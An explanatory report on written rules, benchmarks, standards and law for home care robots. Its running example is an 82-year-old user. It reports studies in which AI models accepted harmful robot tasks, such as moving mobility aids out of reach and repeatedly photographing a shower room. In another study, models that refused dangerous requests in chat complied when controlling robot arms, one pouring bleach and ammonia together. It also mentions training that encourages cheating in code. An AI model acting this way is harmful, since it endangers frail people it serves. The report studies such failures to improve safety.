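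Still, some of the rules would suit a home well. One requires the robot to find out what people choose and respect it, rather than assume they consent. This rule would serve the 82-year-old better than any of the Three Laws. As the table above shows, a list from science fiction also did fairly well on the ASIMOV benchmark, which is closer to everyday life.

The exact wording of a rule may matter less than getting the model to check its own work. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, trained a small text model on a task that encourages cheating in code, which tends to make a model's other answers less ethical. During training, the model also reviewed its own answers using a question based on the Three Laws, and learned to avoid those it judged unethical. Its final ethics score averaged 91 out of 100, compared with 85 for a model trained without this kind of safeguard. Asking "What would Jesus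 do?" or what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do worked about as well. This is limited evidence about robots, because the test used only 24 harmless questions and another language model scored the answers.

### A harder version of the test

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the ASIMOV benchmark with a second version that includes video. One of its written scenarios comes from a real report of a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A model has to identify the likely injury and judge whether a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would reduce the risk of it.

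GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were all more than 90% accurate at identifying the likely injury from a written description. They were worse at judging what an action would do, with a best score of 74%. They were also worse at recognising danger in a video than in a written description. This gap was 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The benchmark also tests whether a model can identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. That may be accurate enough to stop a child from swallowing a pill, but half a second is a long time when an older person is falling.

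The most direct test of written rules used pictures. In one example, the rule was that the robot could lift at most 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, and the model had to point to objects it could safely lift. The models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Extra training on 200 examples gave one Google model a lower violation rate than any of the others. A company could therefore improve how well a robot applies a particular rule with little extra training, if it knew beforehand which rule would cause trouble.

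Newer models have improved on some of these tasks. According to Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a vendor's summary of Google's results, Google's robot models did 6% better than its general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash on written scenarios based on injury reports and 10% better on videos.

### Taking away a mobility aid

An instruction can be harmful without containing any alarming words. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested four chatbots available in December 2023. They asked each chatbot to imagine controlling a robot with arms and to rate how difficult each task on a list was. The list included 31 harmful tasks. In one version of the test, the chatbot also had to rate whether each task was acceptable.

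Copilot accepted one of the harmful tasks, Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. The only task all four accepted was moving people's mobility aids out of their reach, with no mention of permission. Azeem and colleagues quote wheelchair users who say that breaking their wheelchair is like breaking their legs.

A tidying robot could easily leave an older person stranded by accident. If an 82-year-old uses a walking frame and her daughter tells the robot to clear the living room, it might put the frame in a corner. She could be stuck in her chair for hours without being injured, so a model that counts only injuries as harm might not detect a conflict with the First Law. A specific rule, such as "Never move a walking aid out of its user's reach unless she asks", would work better.

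The chatbots were also better at rejecting a harmful task when the instruction named the harm than when it only described it. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A relative who wanted to check on an older woman might phrase a request in much the same way, without calling it spying.

A separate part of the study found that some models treated people differently depending on how the researchers described them. The researchers asked Mistral 7B, a small model, which facial expression a robot should show when it met various people. Its answer was sadness for someone "old" or "elderly" but happiness or surprise for an "older adult". Few people writing a constitution would think to forbid a sad face, but an older person who saw one every morning might find it insulting.

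Azeem and colleagues treat a system as unsafe if it fails even once, much as engineers would ground an aircraft over a failed critical part. This standard is very strict for a model whose behaviour is probabilistic, but it is sensible for a fault as obvious as taking away somebody's wheelchair. A company should fix such a fault before selling the robot.

The chatbots had no constitution and are now old, but one result is encouraging for written rules. When Azeem and colleagues also asked the chatbots whether each task was acceptable, errors fell from roughly a fifth of all answers to an eighth, which suggests that the question alone helped.

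### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

Models can recognise a danger in conversation and still cause it when they control a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five requests that call for caution, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a lithium power bank in water. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for written instructions. When they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused between 18% and 25% of the time, depending on how they controlled it.

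Six of the models also controlled a real robot, and they refused 18% of the 612 trials in which they set the position of its grippers. Three of them refused 41% of another 252 trials in which they set the angles of its joints. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every written request, but it refused none on the real robot.

The models sometimes mistook one object for another, but this doesn't explain all their failures to refuse. In one comparison, Sun and colleagues gave the models the same list of objects whether they were writing a plan or controlling a simulated robot. The models refused to put a power bank in water in 68 of 70 attempts when writing a plan, but never when controlling the robot.

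When the models directed the real robot's grippers, they also refused a harmless request more often than dangerous ones. They refused 70 of 118 requests to stab a doll, but only 8 of 254 requests involving the compressed air or the power bank. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on bleach and ammonia in 21 trials and still tried to pour them together, which produces a toxic gas, in 18 of those trials.

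None of these models had a robot constitution, so the experiment doesn't show that one would fail. Each task also had only one wording, and each model had few trials. But the results support adding a separate check, in which the next action is described in words and compared with the rules, because the models were much more cautious when they answered in text. The check would still depend on an accurate description. If the 82-year-old asks the robot to warm up "that can" and the model mistakes her hairspray for soup, the check won't apply a rule about pressurised cans.

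### A year of small errors

A robot in a home would apply its rules many times a day, so even a low error rate could cause frequent mistakes. Suppose the 82-year-old's robot makes 20 decisions a day in which a rule matters, such as whether to enter a room or answer her daughter's question, or 7,300 a year. If each decision has the same chance *p* of an error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁷³⁰⁰.

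| Error rate per decision | Errors expected in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 73 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.3 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.73 | 52% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.073 | 7% |

The benchmark scores don't belong in this table, because the researchers chose many of the questions for their difficulty and most decisions at home are easier. Most errors would also be minor. If one error in a hundred injured somebody, a robot that made 7.3 errors a year would cause an injury about once every 14 years. But if a company had 10,000 such robots, they would cause about 730 injuries a year.

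Real errors wouldn't be independent either. A model that classifies bananas as fragile may refuse every morning to slice one, and the woman would soon notice and correct the rule. She would be much less likely to notice if it wrongly treated her daughter as having permission to hear about her falls, and it could report every fall to her daughter for months.

A second model that caught nine out of ten errors would reduce 7.3 errors a year to 0.73. It would catch far fewer if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first, which is likely if both come from the same company.

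The benchmarks don't measure how often a robot would break its rules at home. They mostly test single answers about a described or pictured scene, with the relevant facts provided at the time. In Sun and colleagues' experiments a robot acted, but only on one short task at a time. At home, the robot would have to remember in June what the woman had allowed in January, and notice that she now takes longer to answer or has stopped going upstairs. It would also have to keep respecting her refusals after hundreds of conversations with her and her daughter.

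Testing this would take a long trial with someone ready to stop the robot. A robot with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of making 3,000 decisions without an error. So 3,000 correct decisions in a row, or 150 days at 20 a day, would be fairly good evidence that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. Equally good evidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000 would require 300,000 correct decisions in a row, which would take one robot about 41 years, or a hundred robots in a hundred homes about five months.

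## Binding makers and care providers instead of the robot

If a robot misapplies a rule and breaks an older woman's wrist, she can make a claim against the company that built it or the care provider that installed it, but not against the robot. For this reason, many roboticists think Asimov addressed his laws to the wrong party. *Principles of Robotics* objects that the Three Laws treat robots as if they were people, when any law should apply to the people who design and use robots.

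### The British principles

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds British research, held the retreat behind these principles in September 2010 with its counterpart for the arts and humanities. The 14 authors include Sorell, who defends older people's right to take risks, and Winfield, who built robots that simulate the results of their actions. In paraphrase, the five principles are:

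1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are responsible for what robots do, and should design and operate them to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Makers shouldn't use the illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
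5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the government wanted the principles partly because it was worried about people promoting fear of robots in the media. The participants themselves raised the points about responsibility and deception, which matter most to an older person at home.

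*Principles of Robotics* applies its second principle to a robot that collects information about a vulnerable person day and night and sends it to a hospital. The designer has to balance the medical benefit against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment, for example by limiting how long the data is kept and providing an off switch. Under Asimov's First Law, the robot could justify sending all the data.

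The fourth principle concerns what a company might do once a user has become attached to its robot. Suppose a companion robot tells a widow that it will be lonely unless she buys an upgrade for €15 a month. The robot breaks none of the Three Laws unless losing €180 a year counts as harm, but its maker has clearly breached the fourth principle. The group still allows a robot to seem intelligent, provided that people can "lift the curtain" and find out what it is. If that information were in a database, a relative or carer would have to look it up for a user with dementia.

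For the fifth principle, the group preferred to treat robots like cars, which have a registered keeper in Britain, rather than like dogs, which it said did not need one. The invented 82-year-old's robot might have a maker, a provider that lends it out, and a daughter who changes its settings. If it ran over the home help's foot, she could start by contacting whoever was named on the register. Robohub's article on five laws, which closely match these principles, also proposes ombudspeople to mediate between the public, policymakers and the industry.

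### Murphy and Woods's three laws

In 2009 Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, who studies how people work with automated systems, proposed three "laws of responsible robotics". Langman, Capicotto and colleagues (2021), in *Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America*, summarise their objections to Asimov: he makes the robot solely responsible for human safety, doesn't explain how it should interpret orders, and overlooks how poorly many real robots can protect themselves. In paraphrase, the replacements are:

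1. People may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and consistently with the other two laws.

The law on deployment covers the whole system, not just the robot. If the 82-year-old's robot detects a fall but sends the alert to a phone that nobody answers at night, the system has failed even though the robot worked. Murphy and Woods also want robots to carry recorders, like the black boxes in aircraft, so that investigators can find out what went wrong. In a home, a recorder that kept everything would be a surveillance device. It could instead hold only the most recent half hour and save it only after an accident.

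The law on roles replaces Asimov's assumption that any human may give any robot orders. Murphy and Woods would let a robot ignore a hacker, or politely ask someone who exceeds their authority to get a superior's approval. As with the robot at Tufts, somebody must still decide what authority the daughter has.

Handing over control may matter most in physical care. If a motor overheats while the robot is steadying the 82-year-old on the stairs, stopping at once would protect the motor but might leave her without support halfway down. In a smooth handover, the robot would warn her early, bring her hand to the banister, and let go only once she is holding it. Murphy and Woods complain that robots often lack even a sensible response to losing their wireless signal, a predictable problem. They suggest that a robot could return to its base. In a home, this would be a bad rule because the robot might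 leave her lying on the floor.

Murphy and Woods address only one of their three laws, the one on deployment, to people. The other two describe how a robot should behave, though its designers would have to make it do so.

### What the standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Its *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO 13482, 2014) covers personal care robots that serve people, assist them physically or carry them. Makers who follow it must eliminate risks or reduce them to an acceptable level. This allows the weighing that strict priority forbids, but the maker does it once for all its customers, so the 82-year-old has no say in which risks count as acceptable for her.

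The standard excludes medical devices and toys, so it wouldn't cover a rehabilitation robot sold as a medical device or a robot cat sold as a toy. It also states that no complete and internationally recognised limits for pain or injury in a collision existed when it was published. This gap is serious for frail users, who may break a bone in a bump that would only bruise someone younger.

In June 2026 the 2014 edition was still current. Its planned replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, was awaiting formal approval and will cover service robots in homes and businesses. The contents list of a 2024 draft includes autonomous decisions, mental stress, unauthorised use and data privacy, so the standard is getting closer to some of the commandments proposed for care robots.

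The revision may still fall short. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee's argument that it sets no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms suited to the complexities of people and robots working together. The 2024 draft does include verification sections for many hazards, including autonomous decisions. But finding out whether a robot's reminders make someone anxious might take months, whereas a laboratory can measure its braking distance in an afternoon.

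The British Standards Institution (BSI) deals with ethics more directly in BS 8611. The original edition, *Robots and robotic devices. Guide to the ethical design and application* (2016), incorporated the EPSRC principles. In March 2023, BSI replaced it with *Robots and robotic devices. Ethical design and application of robots*, which gives guidance on ethical hazards throughout a robot's life. Because it is only guidance, a company can legally ignore it. A copy costs £232, which will discourage most users from checking whether their robot follows it.

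Two more documents are at an early stage. In January 2026 BSI issued a draft safety standard for comment, *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026). In June the engineering association IEEE approved a project to write recommendations on safety and trust in relationships between people and robots. The project addresses robots that inflate expectations, encourage inappropriate attachment or obscure who is accountable. These problems could all affect a lonely user even if the robot never touches her.

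Britain has no clear framework for regulating care robots in people's homes, according to Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective*. It describes a report in which an engineering institution calls for certification, a dedicated regulator, a system for monitoring safety problems and national safety rules based on ISO 13482. General product-safety and privacy law still applies, but someone with a complaint about a robot's safety, camera and manner might have to take it to several bodies.

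### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It sets safety requirements for makers of machines with powered moving parts, which include most robots that fetch or lift. An annex to ISO's 2024 draft lists the requirements that the new standard is meant to cover, so following the standard could become a convenient way for makers to show that they comply. A talking speaker with no moving parts doesn't count as a machine under the regulation, even if it gives bad advice.

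Two rules in the EU's AI Act resemble proposed commandments. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company did not intend the distortion. It has applied since 2 February 2025.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person in the context. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Under the Act's preamble, providers should also consider the characteristics of vulnerable groups when a system is intended for them. A maker of robots for people with dementia therefore shouldn't assume that a metal arm makes it obvious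 to them that they are dealing with an AI.

Both rules are narrower than the fourth British principle. The widow who pays €180 a year to keep her robot from being "lonely" has been exploited, but a regulator might not consider her loss significant. Telling her she is talking to an AI wouldn't help much either, because she may already know that and still feel sorry for the robot.

### Who enforces each commandment

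The table is a rough guide for the 82-year-old's robot. "Nobody yet" means no outside body has the specific job of enforcing the rule.

| Commandment | What the robot can do | Who answers for it | Who can enforce it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't injure anyone | Slow down, stop, release its grip | Maker | Product-safety regulators and courts |
| Get help after a serious fall | Ask her, then raise the alarm | Maker for the detector, care provider for the response | Courts, usually after she has been hurt |
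| Let her accept her own risks | Warn her once, then help | Whoever sets its rules | Courts if someone confines her, otherwise nobody yet |
| Obey the right person | Check who is speaking | Whoever assigns the roles | Nobody yet |
| Keep itself in working order | Recharge and report faults | Maker and care provider | Courts, if it is faulty |
| Keep her information private | Limit recording, delete files | Maker and care provider | Data-protection regulators |
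| Don't pass for a human | Say that it is a machine | Maker | Regulators, under the EU's AI Act |
| Don't exploit her attachment | Avoid emotional sales talk | Maker | EU regulators, if the harm is significant |
| Don't replace company she wants | Very little | Care provider or council | Nobody yet |

Outside enforcement is strongest for physical safety and data protection, which regulators already police in other products, and weakest for the rules that older people and philosophers have added to Asimov's list. If a robot nags an 82-year-old into giving up her hill walk, a court has no injury to assess, and the maker may even advertise the robot as safer.

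Some proposed laws do cover human contact. Langman and colleagues describe four "New Laws of Robotics" from 2020, one of which is that robots should complement professionals rather than replace them. They consider the laws too vague to serve as regulation. For instance, it is hard to say whether a robot complements a home help if the council cuts her visits from three hours a week to one after the robot arrives.

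### Why liability isn't enough

Liability gives a maker a reason to prevent injuries, but only those that lead to successful claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that an injury costs its victim €20,000 and one victim in ten recovers that sum from the maker. The maker then pays an average of €2,000 per injury. It would lose money on a design change that cost €5,000 for each injury prevented, even though the change would save each victim €20,000. Frail people who depend on the robot may be especially unlikely to claim, so regulators have good reason to check the robot before anyone is hurt.

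Liability also gets harder to assign when a robot takes over from a person. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, notes that a robot's safety depends on its task, which can be hard to identify when the robot is part of a complex system. She also notes that replacing human agency may affect who is responsible. A night carer who ignores a cry for help is plainly at fault, but if a robot fails to respond, the maker may blame the provider for a wrong telephone number, the provider may blame the microphone, and both may blame the daughter for turning down its sensitivity.

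A robot's task can also change after the sale. A company might test a robot for carrying trays, but its 82-year-old user may start leaning on it when she stands up. The maker shouldn't be responsible for everything a customer might try, but anyone who has watched an unsteady person cross a room could foresee this. ISO 13482 covers reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. So the maker should either build the robot to take her weight or have it move out of reach and warn her before she tries to lean on it.

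### Alone with the robot at night

Any duty of this kind has to be built into the robot's behaviour. A company can't meet a duty to prevent crushed fingers without building a gripper that lets go, and it can't respect an older person's refusals if its robot ignores the word "no". Holding humans responsible doesn't determine what the robot does when no one is directing it. Makers therefore still need the explicit rules and robot constitutions that researchers have tested, as ways to carry out their duties.

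A care provider could have people supervise robots remotely. Suppose a centre covers 500 homes, each robot asks for help once every ten nights, and each request takes 12 minutes on average. The centre then gets 50 requests a night, or ten hours of work in an eight-hour shift, so it needs at least two operators. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives these results:

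| Operators | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those that do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 16% | 7 minutes |

The provider can shorten the queue by hiring a third operator, but no rule in the robot can shorten it. Still, no operator can catch the 82-year-old as she falls, and the robot has to act by itself during a 16-minute wait. It should keep talking to her, put a blanket within reach, and call an ambulance without waiting for an operator if she stops answering.

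### Ethics of techno-care

Robot care involves three parties: the person who needs care, the machine, and the relative or professional who uses it to provide care. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, argues that no existing framework suits this arrangement. Medical ethics deals with consent but not with how engineers design a machine, and robot ethics often uses "autonomy" to mean the robot's independence rather than the patient's. The ethics of care, a moral theory about caring relationships, assumes that the carer is a person who can feel for someone else.

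Tamir calls care by robots and smart devices "techno-care" and proposes an ethics for it, meant to guide programmers, care providers and policymakers. It has seven elements:

- designs that are sensitive to the person's dignity and vulnerability
- no more deception than her wellbeing requires
- openness about the fact that a machine is caring for her, and about what it can do
- collection of only the data that her care needs, with no other use unless she or her representative consents
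- respect for her values and wishes, including informed consent to the robot
- human accountability for any harm
- designs that suit people from different cultures

Tamir suggests, as an example of sensitive design, that a robot could turn its head away while helping someone dress. Langman and colleagues mention a dishonest version, in which the robot averts its "gaze" while a hidden camera records. The person getting dressed can't tell the two apart, but an inspector with access to the machine could, which is a good argument for giving a regulator that access.

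The elements on deception and openness conflict. Tamir thinks a robot may need a human likeness to win a person's trust and cooperation, and would accept deception if it improves the person's wellbeing without harming their dignity and autonomy more than a human carer would. But informed consent requires the person to know they are dealing with a robot. Tamir recognises that requiring people to see through the disguise before they consent could defeat its purpose. The makers who would judge whether deception is necessary also profit from more appealing robots. Before using deception, they should have to show in a trial that a plainly mechanical version doesn't work as well.

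Tamir describes the framework as preliminary and theoretical, and wants randomised trials of care robots before they come into ordinary use. Tamir cites a study of a Japanese nursing home where robots failed to save labour and staff spent time on the machines that they had previously spent with residents. Tamir also imagines health insurers offering a choice between expensive human care and cheaper techno-care, in which case poorer people might accept a robot only because they couldn't afford human care.

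Like BS 8611, the framework binds nobody until a law or contract adopts it, but a council that lends out robots could use a contract rather than wait for new legislation. It could require the supplier to state who answers alarms at night and within how many minutes, and to let an independent inspector examine the software. It could also promise the 82-year-old in writing that her home help will keep coming.
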